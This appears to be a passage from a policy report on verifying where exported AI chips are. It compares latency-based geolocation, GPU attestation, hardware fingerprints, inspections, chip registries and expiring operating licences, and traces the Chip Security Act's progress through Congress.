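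Alpay and Alpay (2026) report the most detailed public results on AI hardware in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented five GPUs from cloud companies and reported location measurements for three of the servers. In two of these tests, their landmark servers were part of RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices around the world. They also checked whether the measurements would rule out false locations. All distances below assume that signals travel at the fibre speed.

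| Server tested | Landmarks used | Smallest circle (radius) | Result | False locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Right continent only | Rejected 9, wrongly accepted Reykjavik |
| Server with a V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the stated site | Rejected all 11 |
| Server with a B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the stated site | Rejected all 11 |

The V100 is an older Nvidia data-centre chip and the B200 a recent one, but the difference in precision came mainly from the distance to the nearest landmark. The landmark nearest the B200 got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the chip could be at most 79 km away at the fibre speed, or about 118 km at the vacuum speed. Alpay and Alpay also had to discard one of their original 169 measurements for the B200. A device listed as being far away had replied in under a millisecond, which was physically impossible,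 so the listed location was probably wrong.

These results are good evidence that nearby landmarks can place a cooperative server to within tens of kilometres. They are weaker evidence about chips, because the landmarks measured the time to an open network port on the server. The B200 chip took no part in that exchange and did not have to sign anything. The false locations listed for the Sofia test included Sydney, Tokyo and New York, which are much easier to rule out than a site just across a border. Alpay and Alpay also judged the B200 result against the location stated by the cloud company.

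There is less public information about trials in which a chip proves its identity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that developers have built a "rudimentary version" for Nvidia's H100. Transformer reports that an H100 demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service. Neither account states who ran the test, how many chips it covered or how large the errors were.

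The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for making location checks compulsory, gives the method's precision as about 50 miles (80 km). To prove that a chip is within 80 km, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, a landmark server must receive a reply within about half a millisecond. That precision may be realistic in a city with its own landmark server, and the B200 result came fairly close to it, but the V100 result shows that the method does not achieve it everywhere.

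Reuters reported in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* that Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own version. The software measures the delay between a chip and servers that Nvidia runs. An Nvidia official said only that its precision was on par with other internet-based services. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* adds that the software can indicate which country a chip is in. That would be enough for many export-control purposes if the software were reliable, but outsiders can't judge from Nvidia's description how often it would be wrong.

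### How many servers, and at what cost?

In 2024 IAPS estimated that several dozen landmark servers would be enough to check worldwide that chips were not in restricted countries. It estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, fifty servers would cost about $0.4 million to $1.1 million over three years, which roughly fits its overall estimate of less than $1 million for several years.

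Later estimates are much higher because they include more servers and a higher price for each. Transformer reports an IAPS figure of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, and Avellar and Grunewald give the total as $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They add less than $1 million for developing the firmware, the built-in software that would let existing chips take part. The increase is probably due in part to the fact that locating chips precisely takes more servers than ruling out a few countries.

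Even the highest estimate, $12.5 million, is small compared with the value of the chips. It would buy about 420 chips at the price in the C4ADS records, about $30,000 each.

Renting existing cloud servers, as in the H100 demonstration, could reduce the cost. But the implementation memo warns that some cloud companies send traffic through their own private networks, which can add delay. If a landmark server has a poor connection, many honest owners would be unable to prove where their chips are. The memo recommends using data centres connected directly to the internet providers that chip owners use.

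### What nobody has tested in public

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies software-based timing as feasible in the near term. But no public trial has timed signed replies from a large number of AI chips at independently confirmed locations in several countries, so nobody outside the companies involved knows how often honest owners would fail the check. That failure rate matters more to a regulator than the average error. If 5 per cent of 100,000 honestly held chips failed, officials would have 5,000 to investigate.

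The hardest locations are also untested. The false locations that Alpay and Alpay list are mostly thousands of kilometres from the true one. A landmark server in Hanoi would have to distinguish between places about 130 km apart, with less than a millisecond for the whole exchange. Whether it could would depend largely on how long an H100 or B200 takes to sign a challenge, and none of the accounts of the trials includes that time.

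US technology trade associations have argued that the method should be validated "at a global deployment scale" before any law requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that this is circular, because nobody can test a system on that scale without deploying it. But a much smaller trial would answer most of the open questions. A few hundred chips in cities such as Johor, Hanoi, Seoul and Warsaw would be enough to measure signing times and make a first estimate of how often honest owners fail the check. As part of the trial, some owners could try to cheat with private fibre lines or selective delays.

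Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology, has proposed a testbed that could host experiments of this kind. Its proposal, *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, describes a working cluster of chips on which an independent team would try to defeat verification methods. Lucid would not see the test plan in advance, and the results would be published even if they were negative. The proposal covers claims about AI hardware in general, but its example is a claim about what a cluster was used for, so a test of location would still need chips and landmark servers in more than one place.

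## How can the verifier know that the right chip answered?

A timed reply limits the distance between the landmark server and whatever signed the challenge. If the secret key exists only inside one chip, the reply also limits the distance to that chip. But suppose an owner in Johor copies the key from a chip to a cheap computer in the same building, then sends the chip to Shenzhen. The computer signs each challenge within 2 milliseconds, and the signature passes the check. This shows that a copy of the key is within 300 km of the server in Singapore, but the chip is in China. More landmark servers would only locate the computer more precisely.

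The check therefore works only if the key can't leave the chip, or if the chip has some other identity that its owner can't copy to another machine.

### How a chip proves its identity today

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can already prove their identity, though for a different purpose. In a mode called confidential computing, the chip and its server protect a cloud customer's code and data from the company that runs the server. Before sending anything, the customer needs evidence that a genuine GPU with unaltered firmware is at the other end. Much of the system is proprietary, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works on an H100, partly by intercepting messages between the GPU and its driver software. The GPU proves its identity in four steps:

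1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key, the device identity key, into tiny fuses on the chip. Nvidia also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine GPU.
2. Each time the GPU starts, it combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to make a second key, the attestation key. It uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for this new key.
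3. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key back to Nvidia. It uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, because tampered software on the server could supply a false one. It also asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked.
4. The GPU signs a report with the attestation key. The report contains hashes of the firmware and settings, which the verifier compares with Nvidia's reference values.

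According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the report also includes a new random number from the verifier, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. In a location check, the verifier could examine the certificates beforehand and time only the signature.

Customers can have Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service check the evidence and issue a signed statement of the result. Nvidia says the service collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity, so the company already gets weak evidence of where these chips are. A verifier can run the check itself, but Intel, which offers its own attestation service, notes that a local check still needs Nvidia's reference values and certificate status. Under a treaty, a foreign government would have to trust a US company to say which keys are genuine.

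A chip can also fail attestation when nobody has tampered with it. Some Hopper GPUs permanently switch off faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements in the report. NVIDIA warns that older drivers don't recognise this repair as legitimate, so attestation fails.

### Which chips support attestation

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists three GPU generations that support confidential computing and attestation: Hopper (including the H100 and H200), Blackwell (including the B200), and Rubin. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the attestation procedure for a single GPU is the same on Hopper and Blackwell. The server also needs an Intel or AMD processor with matching security features.

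The A100, which Nvidia is still not allowed to sell to China, is from the earlier Ampere generation and predates this system. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia planned to offer its location software on Blackwell first, because Blackwell has more attestation features than Hopper or Ampere, and that it was still examining options for the older chips.

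### When the owner is the suspect

Researchers have shown that someone with physical access to hardware can expose secret keys of this kind. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone could do this to Nvidia's GPUs, but they do not claim that anyone has.

Nvidia designed the system to protect customers from the company running the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) say in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that it covers software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as tapping the connections between the GPU and the rest of the server, but not "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues explain that modern packaging makes sophisticated attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A cloud company would have little reason to risk destroying a chip to read one customer's data, but an owner who wants to divert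 a chip would gain from extracting its key and can work on it in private for months.

The risk of damage still protects the verifier, because a smuggler needs both the key and a working chip. Each GPU also has its own key, so the smuggler has to repeat the attack for every chip. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and otherwise destroys a chip worth v, the average extra cost of each chip successfully freed is

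(c + (1 − p) · v) / p

Suppose that an attempt costs $10,000 and works half the time on a $30,000 chip. The smuggler would pay an extra $50,000 per usable chip, which would probably deter most commercial smugglers. If a better technique cost $1,000 and worked 95 per cent of the time, the extra cost would be only about $2,600. These figures are invented, but they show why a fused key may be good enough against a small reseller and inadequate against a government that wants 100,000 chips and can pay to develop a reliable technique. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly describes a substantial but narrowing gap between today's commercial attestation and attestation that could resist a state with physical access.

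Nvidia can revoke a key that it knows someone has copied, but a signature from the copy looks the same as one from the original. Replies from two distant places at once would prove that someone had copied the key, though a smuggler has no reason to let the diverted chip reply.

### Identity from manufacturing variation

Chips of the same design differ slightly because manufacturers can't make every transistor exactly alike. A physical unclonable function (PUF) uses these differences to identify a chip. *Public-Key Based Authentication Architecture for IoT Devices Using PUF* (2020) traces the idea to work by Pappu in 2001 and describes a common version based on SRAM, a type of memory. Each SRAM cell has six transistors, and small mismatches between them determine whether the cell tends to settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The pattern across thousands of cells would be extremely hard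 to reproduce in another chip.

*Improving DRAM Performance, Security, and Reliability* (2021) describes one way to use a PUF. A server first enrols a device by recording its responses to various challenges. Later, the server sends one of those challenges and checks whether the response matches the record. Alternatively, the chip can use the PUF to recreate a secret key each time it starts. The key then doesn't have to be stored while the power is off, but it is still inside the chip while the chip is running, so an owner with enough skill might be able to extract it.

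The pattern varies slightly from one start to the next. If each bit has a 5 per cent chance of coming out wrong, a 128-bit key will be entirely right in only 0.95^128 of starts, or about one in 700. PUFs therefore need error correction that works under changing conditions. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) examines how temperature affects these patterns in small devices.

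A purpose-built PUF has to be part of the chip's design, so it can't help with chips already sold. To get around this, Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, searched for usable patterns in ordinary processors and in the shared memory of Nvidia GPUs, neither of which was advertised as containing PUFs. For AI chips, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the security and feasibility of PUFs need more research.

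### Enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering

Another option is to detect physical tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed enclosure that would contain a separate processor to supervise the AI chip. If the enclosure detected a break-in, it would wipe the secrets inside, so that a smuggler couldn't copy the key, and it could permanently disable the chip by blowing fuses. But a faulty sensor could do the same to an honest owner's chip, and the designers say that reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years.

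Tamper evidence is a more modest goal. A tamper-evident enclosure may not stop an owner from reaching the key, but it shows an inspector that someone has opened it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that this is the right standard for AI hardware, as it is for IAEA inspections, because absolute protection is unrealistic.

Inspectors with a list of serial numbers can already tell when a chip is missing. The enclosure helps when an owner brings a diverted chip back in time for the visit, because damage to it would show that someone might have copied the chip's key. Inspectors can also visit a random sample of chips instead of all of them, if they can recognise the damage.

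### Fingerprints from a chip's behaviour

Software can also measure the effects of manufacturing variation. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed that a website could help track visitors by measuring small speed differences between the processing units in their GPUs, even when two visitors had the same GPU model. Tee and Happel propose using this kind of fingerprint instead of a secret key in location checks. They presented their test at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

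The method identifies a GPU by the order in which its parts reach a shared counter. An H200 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its calculations. In each round, one thread (a sequence of instructions) on each multiprocessor reads the counter and adds one to it. The value it reads shows how many other threads reached the counter before it. The order varies from one GPU to another, and the values from many rounds form the fingerprint.

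The verifier supplies a random number, called a seed, which determines which threads take part and how long each one waits. A different seed produces a different fingerprint, so the owner can't reuse an old answer. Before a chip is sold, the verifier would run the test with many seeds and store the results. In each later check, it would send a seed it had not used before and time the reply. The distance between a new fingerprint a and a stored one b is the sum of the differences between their values:

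d(a, b) = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

The smallest distance gives the best match. Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the test on each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, 480 runs in total. They used eight runs from each set of ten as the stored record and the other two as tests. The closest match was the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. When they used the better match from a pair of runs, they identified every GPU correctly, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent.

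They did not test whether a fingerprint stays the same over a GPU's lifetime, after transport or a restart, or at different temperatures. A chip registered at a factory and installed in Johor would go through most of these changes before its first check.

The long running time is another problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made it half a per cent faster would save 14.5 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel from Singapore to Hainan and back at the speed of light. The owner could then move the chip to Hainan without the reply arriving late. Normal variation of half a per cent in the running time would cause the same uncertainty. Many short challenges, each timed separately, might reduce the problem, since half a per cent of 1 millisecond gives a signal time to travel less than a kilometre each way. Tee and Happel did not test whether such short runs could identify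 a GPU.

The method is secure only if an attacker without live access to the chip cannot produce the right fingerprint in time, even if the attacker knows the program and has other GPUs' answers to the same seed. An owner could also collect many answers from the chip before moving it and try to build a model that predicts the rest. Tee and Happel acknowledge that this condition is hard to meet. They say that establishing the method's security would probably take several rounds of trying to break it and improving it. They suggest developing several fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who defeated one might still be caught by another.

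### Topology certificates

Alpay and Alpay measure a different property, the time each streaming multiprocessor takes to read from different parts of the GPU's memory. Their "topology certificate" combines a summary of these times, hashes of the program and settings, and the network measurements they used to estimate location.

They tested stability by running an RTX 5090, a gaming card, at full load for six hours and measuring it about once a minute. Reading times averaged about 350 clock cycles and typically varied by only 0.09. This is strong evidence of stability over six hours, but the median temperature was 62°C, and they did not systematically test the card at other temperatures or after months of use.

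They reported 100 per cent accuracy in telling one RTX 5090 from one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 188 streaming multiprocessors instead of 170, so the result is little evidence that the method can tell identical chips apart. They acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for the claim that two GPUs of the same model can be distinguished. Their measurements are better evidence that a verifier could detect the wrong model of chip. An H200's multiprocessors fell into two groups of 66 and a B200's into two groups of 74, while the older V100 showed no such division.

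Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint stops an owner from using a computer in a permitted place to answer for a chip elsewhere. Their B200 test did not show this, because the chip took no part in the timed network exchange. They measured its memory separately, and a full set of readings took about 2.5 seconds. Recording both results in one certificate does not prove that they came from the same place. The fingerprint would have to be part of the timed reply, and the long running time would then be a problem again.

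### From 24 chips to millions

A test that picks the best match gets harder as the number of stored chips grows, because there are more chances of finding a closer but wrong one. Suppose that each wrong chip independently has a probability q of matching better than the right one. With N chips on record, the chance of a correct identification is

(1 − q)^(N − 1)

An accuracy of 98.8 per cent with 24 chips implies that q is about 0.05 per cent. At that rate, accuracy would fall to about 59 per cent with 1,000 chips and below 1 per cent with 10,000. It might fall less steeply, because some errors may have come from unusually noisy runs. But the perfect score from paired runs doesn't rule out a similar decline, since its confidence interval includes an error rate of 1.5 per cent.

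A location check can avoid this search because the owner says which chip is answering, so the verifier only has to compare the reply with that chip's record. The verifier must still decide how close a match to require. If the limit is so strict that it rejects 1 per cent of replies from the right chip, checking each of the 275,000 Nvidia chips that Epoch estimates Malaysia imported would produce about 2,750 false alarms. If the limit is too loose, an owner may find another chip that passes. For example, if one chip in 10,000 were similar enough, an owner with 10,000 chips would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one substitute for a given chip. The substitute could then answer for both itself and the diverted chip.

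Checking several seeds should reduce both kinds of error. Tee and Happel expect that a larger system would need more fingerprints at registration and at each check. But eight runs for each seed take about 23 seconds, so registering enough seeds for one check a day over five years would take nearly 12 hours per chip. Using several seeds in each check would multiply that time.

Research on web tracking offers limited reassurance that a verifier could recognise a chip by its fingerprint. Bitdefender's *Researchers discover how to use GPU based fingerprinting for user tracking* reports that the DrawnApart researchers collected data from 2,550 devices. Adding GPU fingerprints to an existing tracking method increased the typical time it could follow a device from 17.5 to 28 days. An export regulator would need to recognise a chip for years, and the tracking method also used other information about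 each device.

### Existing chips and new designs

| Method | Could it work on chips already sold? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Fused key and attestation | Yes, on Hopper and later Nvidia generations | An owner may be able to copy the key |
| Fingerprint from behaviour | Possibly, through software | Untested over time and on large numbers of chips |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Possibly, if inspectors can fit it | Inspectors have to visit |
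| Enclosure that wipes secrets | Probably not without new hardware | High security could take years to develop |
| Purpose-built PUF | No | Needs a new chip design and more research |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that new on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread. The estimate is not specifically about PUFs or enclosures, but if new designs for these followed the same schedule and work started at the end of 2026, they would not be widespread until sometime between 2032 and 2034.

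Fingerprinting software could reach existing chips sooner, but the verifier would first have to register them. The verifier could confirm which chip it was measuring by using the fused key, provided the owner had not already copied it, or by sending an inspector. Chips that smugglers have already moved are unlikely to be registered.

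## What if a chip never answers?

A verifier can't time a reply from a chip that sends nothing, and a smuggler can keep a diverted chip off the internet. Some honestly held chips don't reply either, because they have broken down or are in an air-gapped data centre, which is cut off from outside networks for security. Avellar and Grunewald point out that timed replies also reveal little about chips before installation, while they are in transit or in a warehouse.

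### What silence proves

Silence is strong evidence of diversion only if few honest chips are silent. Suppose that smugglers have diverted 1,000 of 100,000 exported chips and keep them all offline, and that 5 per cent of the other 99,000 are also silent, which is 4,950 chips. The chance that a silent chip is a diverted one is

1,000 / (1,000 + 4,950) ≈ 0.17

or about 17 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a chip picked at random. If only 0.5 per cent of the honest chips were silent, the chance would be 67 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a rule on silent chips should give honest owners a reason to reply or to explain in advance why they can't.

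### Rules for silent chips

A rule could require every exported chip to check in once a week, and allow the owner 30 days after a missed check-in to reconnect the chip or account for it. The grace period gives owners time to fix a network fault before they are accused of anything, but it also gives a smuggler a month to move the chip and close the company that bought it. With a shorter period, investigators could start searching sooner but would get more false alarms.

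Owners who know their chips won't respond could declare this beforehand and accept inspections instead. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, describes on-site audits as a way for the bill to accommodate air-gapped data centres.

An owner can hide a diverted chip by reporting it as broken. The verifier could ask to see the chip, or look for owners who report too many failures. If 2 per cent of chips normally failed each year, an owner with 10,000 would report about 200. A report of 600 would stand out, but 20 diverted chips added to the usual 200 would not.

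*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verification, says that the check deters less if a cheat can pass off suspicious signs as malfunctions, but that false alarms will soon wreck the agreement if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. The essay recommends testing the system to learn which faults are common, then agreeing on a procedure that requires more disclosure at each step until the cause is found to be either technical error or malice. For a silent chip, this procedure would fit with Avellar and Grunewald's suggestion to use timed replies first, then send an inspector or ask for a video tour when something looks wrong. They warn that an owner can stage a video or generate one with AI.

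If the owner still can't account for the chip, the seller could refuse to supply any more. This penalty doesn't require proof of smuggling, and it would hurt a cloud company that needs new chips every year. Nvidia reportedly already uses its sales as leverage. Tom's Hardware reports that cloud companies in South-East Asia must join its tracking programme to become official partners, which gives them preferred access to chips. But the penalty wouldn't deter a shell company that planned to disappear after one purchase. A refundable deposit on each chip would cost such a buyer money, though a smuggler might just add it to the resale price.

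### Sending an inspector

An inspector can find a missing chip without any reply from it. Suppose that 1 per cent of an owner's chips are missing and the inspector asks to see 300, picked at random from a list of serial numbers. By the usual sampling formula, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

or about 95 per cent. The sample is much less use for finding a small leak. If 0.1 per cent of the chips are missing, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and for an owner with 100,000 chips that is still 100 chips, worth about $3 million at the price in the C4ADS trade records.

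Finding one missing chip is also little help in estimating how many others are missing. If exactly one of the 300 chips is missing, the missing share of the whole stock could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 1.8 per cent, or between one and 180 chips in a stock of 10,000.

The calculation assumes the list is complete. An owner who bought 10,000 chips and sold 100 to a smuggler could list only the remaining 9,900, and every chip the inspector picked would be there. The list therefore has to come from the manufacturer's or exporter's records. Because an owner can move labels to substitute hardware, the inspector should also confirm each chip's identity by having it sign a challenge on the spot.

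The calculation also assumes that chips stay where they are. An owner with two data centres could show the same chips at one on Monday and at the other on Thursday, unless the inspector records serial numbers. An owner warned of a visit might also bring diverted chips back. If the owner retrieved 80 per cent of them in time, the inspector's chance of finding a gap would drop from 95 to 45 per cent.

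The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic on-site audits" as one acceptable check but does not require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman (2026) objects to this in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. She says she has no legal background, but the objection is sound because predictable visits let an owner prepare.

Even a surprise visit shows only where the chips are that day. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* cites a report in The Information that after equipment passed inspection, smugglers dismantled it and shipped the chips to China. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has an interest in showing that inspections fail, but nothing about an ordinary visit would stop smugglers from doing this.

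Inspections also take a lot of labour. Shavit assumed that one inspector could examine the training records of 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, 300 chips would take one person nearly four months, though confirming only a chip's identity should be quicker. Inspecting a small owner takes nearly as much work as inspecting a large one. If one chip is missing from a stock of 100, an inspector has to check 95 of them for a 95 per cent chance of noticing. A smuggler could therefore make inspections much less efficient by spreading purchases over many small companies.

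### Inspections under a treaty

Under export controls, the inspector is usually checking a company. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Under such an agreement, the cheater would be a state, with far more money and skill than a smuggling ring.

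Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that declared chips do not leave. The cameras would monitor the chips between visits, provided the host country can't tamper with them. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could begin immediately, whereas location checks that rely on the chip probably need better protection for its secret key.

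Inspections would let foreigners into some of a country's most sensitive buildings, while a timed reply can reveal only a chip's general location. A government might therefore accept timed replies and refuse inspections. Scher and Thiergart argue that the job is easier if few countries hold large numbers of AI chips, since fewer governments then have to agree. They also recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, who may know that chips were moved even if the chips never reply.

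### Which check finds more for the money?

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways of locating exported chips in their 2026 study *Tracking AI Chips*. In an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise explains that they examined five kinds of check:

- inspections in person;
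- mail-in inspections;
- inspections by video;
- software that keeps an inventory;
- methods that estimate a chip's location, by satellite signals, by the networks it connects to or by timed replies.

They required a check to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and timed replies met all four requirements. The others were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate enough or could not be verified.

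The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would detect. Timed replies found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine timed replies with a few inspections.

This combination saves money because it requires fewer checks. In the invented figures, 17 per cent of the silent chips are diverted. An inspector who picks only from the silent chips needs 17 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing, compared with about 300 when picking from all chips.

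Published cost estimates support the same conclusion. The highest estimate Avellar and Grunewald give for a worldwide network of landmark servers is $12.5 million a year. If an inspector costs $250,000 a year, including travel, the same money would pay for 50 inspectors, who could check 50,000 chips a year at Shavit's rate. That is less than a fifth of the chips that Epoch estimates Malaysia alone imported in 2024 and 2025.

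CSET's result is reasonably strong evidence about how the two methods rank, because it held across many scenarios. It is weaker evidence about how well the timed-reply method would work, because a simulation has to use an assumed rate at which honest chips fail to reply in time, and nobody has published a measurement of that rate. Feldgoise himself says the method has serious limitations.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the US government $12 million between 2026 and 2031, if Congress provides the money. That figure leaves out spending by companies, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says would have to prove where their chips are.

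### Serial numbers and sworn declarations

Inspectors and landmark servers both need a list of chips to check. A registry would record each chip's serial number at the factory, every change of owner or location, and its destruction. It could reveal a chip that nobody admits to owning, two owners who claim the same chip, or a buyer whose purchases far exceed the capacity of its data centre. For export controls, IAPS recommends combining a central registry with timed replies.

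The records are cheap to store but hard to keep accurate. Feldgoise notes that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each would have to report the transfer. Semiconductor Engineering describes an older practice in which employees watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. That was expensive, open to abuse and hard to do for millions of chips.

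The registry's weak point is that most entries made after a chip leaves the factory are statements by people who may be lying. A smuggler can register a sale to a shell company or falsely report that a chip was scrapped. A rule could require a witness when an owner destroys chips, but this adds to the cost. The registry also starts out incomplete, because it has no reliable entries for chips that changed hands before it existed.

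A sworn declaration is cheaper still. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists statements by companies among the checks that the draft Chip Security Act would accept. A declaration gives investigators a specific claim to compare with other evidence, though it detects nothing by itself. If the claim is false, prosecutors may be able to charge the signer without tracing the chip. This should deter a company with assets and known managers in a country that will prosecute them, but not someone using a false name. Hao Global's guilty plea shows that smugglers are willing to falsify official paperwork.

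### Looking for the data centre

Large groups of chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. A verifier could look for these from outside, without a list of chips or the owner's help. Satellite photographs can show construction, power lines and cooling equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that infrared images can also reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, and that a verifier can use estimates of a site's power use to roughly estimate its computing capacity.

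The method works best on very large sites. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, drew an average of only about 150 kilowatts, roughly what 120 American homes use. A modern cluster of 5,000 B200 chips would draw about 5 megawatts at 1 kilowatt per chip, as many factories do. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of about this size could jointly carry out a large training run, so a developer who wanted to hide one could avoid building a single conspicuous data centre.

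Power use is also a poor guide to what a site is doing. Climate simulations and financial models can use as much electricity as AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. But the software relied on detailed measurements from inside cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. No published study has measured how often detection by power use raises false alarms.

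The effort needed to search from outside depends on how many suspicious sites the verifier has to follow up. For export controls, even correctly detecting a data centre may prove little, because China has many lawful ones and a satellite image can't show whether a site contains Huawei chips, licensed H200s or smuggled Blackwells. Remote detection is more useful under a treaty that requires countries to declare every large site, since finding an undeclared one would be evidence of a violation.

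Scher and Thiergart still expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors can start counting at the factory, whereas a hidden data centre could be anywhere. They recommend doing both.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Another proposal is to make a silent chip stop working. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2024), has proposed "operating licenses" for data-centre AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes designs in which a chip holds an allowance that shrinks as it calculates. Renewal could work like this:

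1. The chip generates a new random number and sends it to the licensing authority.
2. The authority decides whether to renew. It might first require a timed reply that shows the chip is in a permitted place.
3. If it agrees, it signs a licence containing the random number and a new allowance.
4. The chip checks the signature with a public key built into it during manufacture, then adds the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops.

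In a design by Petrie, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each check the licence separately, so disabling one does not unlock the whole chip. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand circuits would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, announced plans for a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking AI chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. A check at start-up would let a chip keep running until someone restarted it, while a shrinking allowance would stop it during use. Foster also cosponsors the more cautious Chip Security Act. Its 2025 draft put off measures such as slowing chips down until after a feasibility study, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International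 Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

The main argument for expiring licences is that they make a smuggled chip worthless without anyone having to find it. If a licence lasts 90 days and a chip is useful for four years, a buyer who can't renew gets about 6 per cent of the chip's working life, and few people would pay a smuggler's price for that. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* adds that licensing could give countries more confidence that their rivals are also complying with an agreement.

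But a mistake would also shut down an honest owner's chip. If one renewal in 10,000 failed by mistake, an owner with 100,000 chips and 90-day licences would have about 41 chips shut down a year, each staying off until someone corrected the error. Daily licences would leave a smuggler with almost no use of a stolen chip, but they would raise the honest owner's failures to 3,650 a year. Staff could carry licences into an air-gapped data centre on a storage device, but the authority could not time a reply from the chip, so it would need an inspector to confirm the location before each renewal.

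Nobody has yet shown that the mechanism could withstand an owner who tries to remove it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that no working prototype of on-chip metering exists, and that Petrie's small circuits are physically exposed across the chip. Adapting the performance counters already on the H100 would be cheaper but less secure, because the owner can reach them through the firmware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* says that protecting licensed chips against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, needs further research.

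Foreign buyers may also refuse chips that another government can switch off. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a Chinese regulator's claim that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. Expiring licences would make remote shutdown part of the published design. The parties to a treaty would have to agree on who holds the key that signs the licences, because whoever holds it could stop the other side's data centres by not renewing their licences.

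## What do current laws and products require, and who objects?

As of 4 December 2026, no US law required the owner of an exported AI chip to show where it was. The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect the diversion of each advanced chip sent abroad, and congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to that year's defence bill. Nvidia had begun to require some of its foreign customers to use tracking software.

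### How the bill reached the defence package

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. A week later, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) with Bill Foster and six others, making four Republicans and four Democrats in all. The original bill would have given exporters 180 days after it became law to equip every covered chip with location verification, according to the clause quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

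The House Rules Committee's July 2025 redraft, *Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year and allowed audits and company certifications as alternatives. The original also required the Commerce Department to study how to verify what a chip is computing and how to change the way smuggled chips work, but the 2026 text mentions neither subject.

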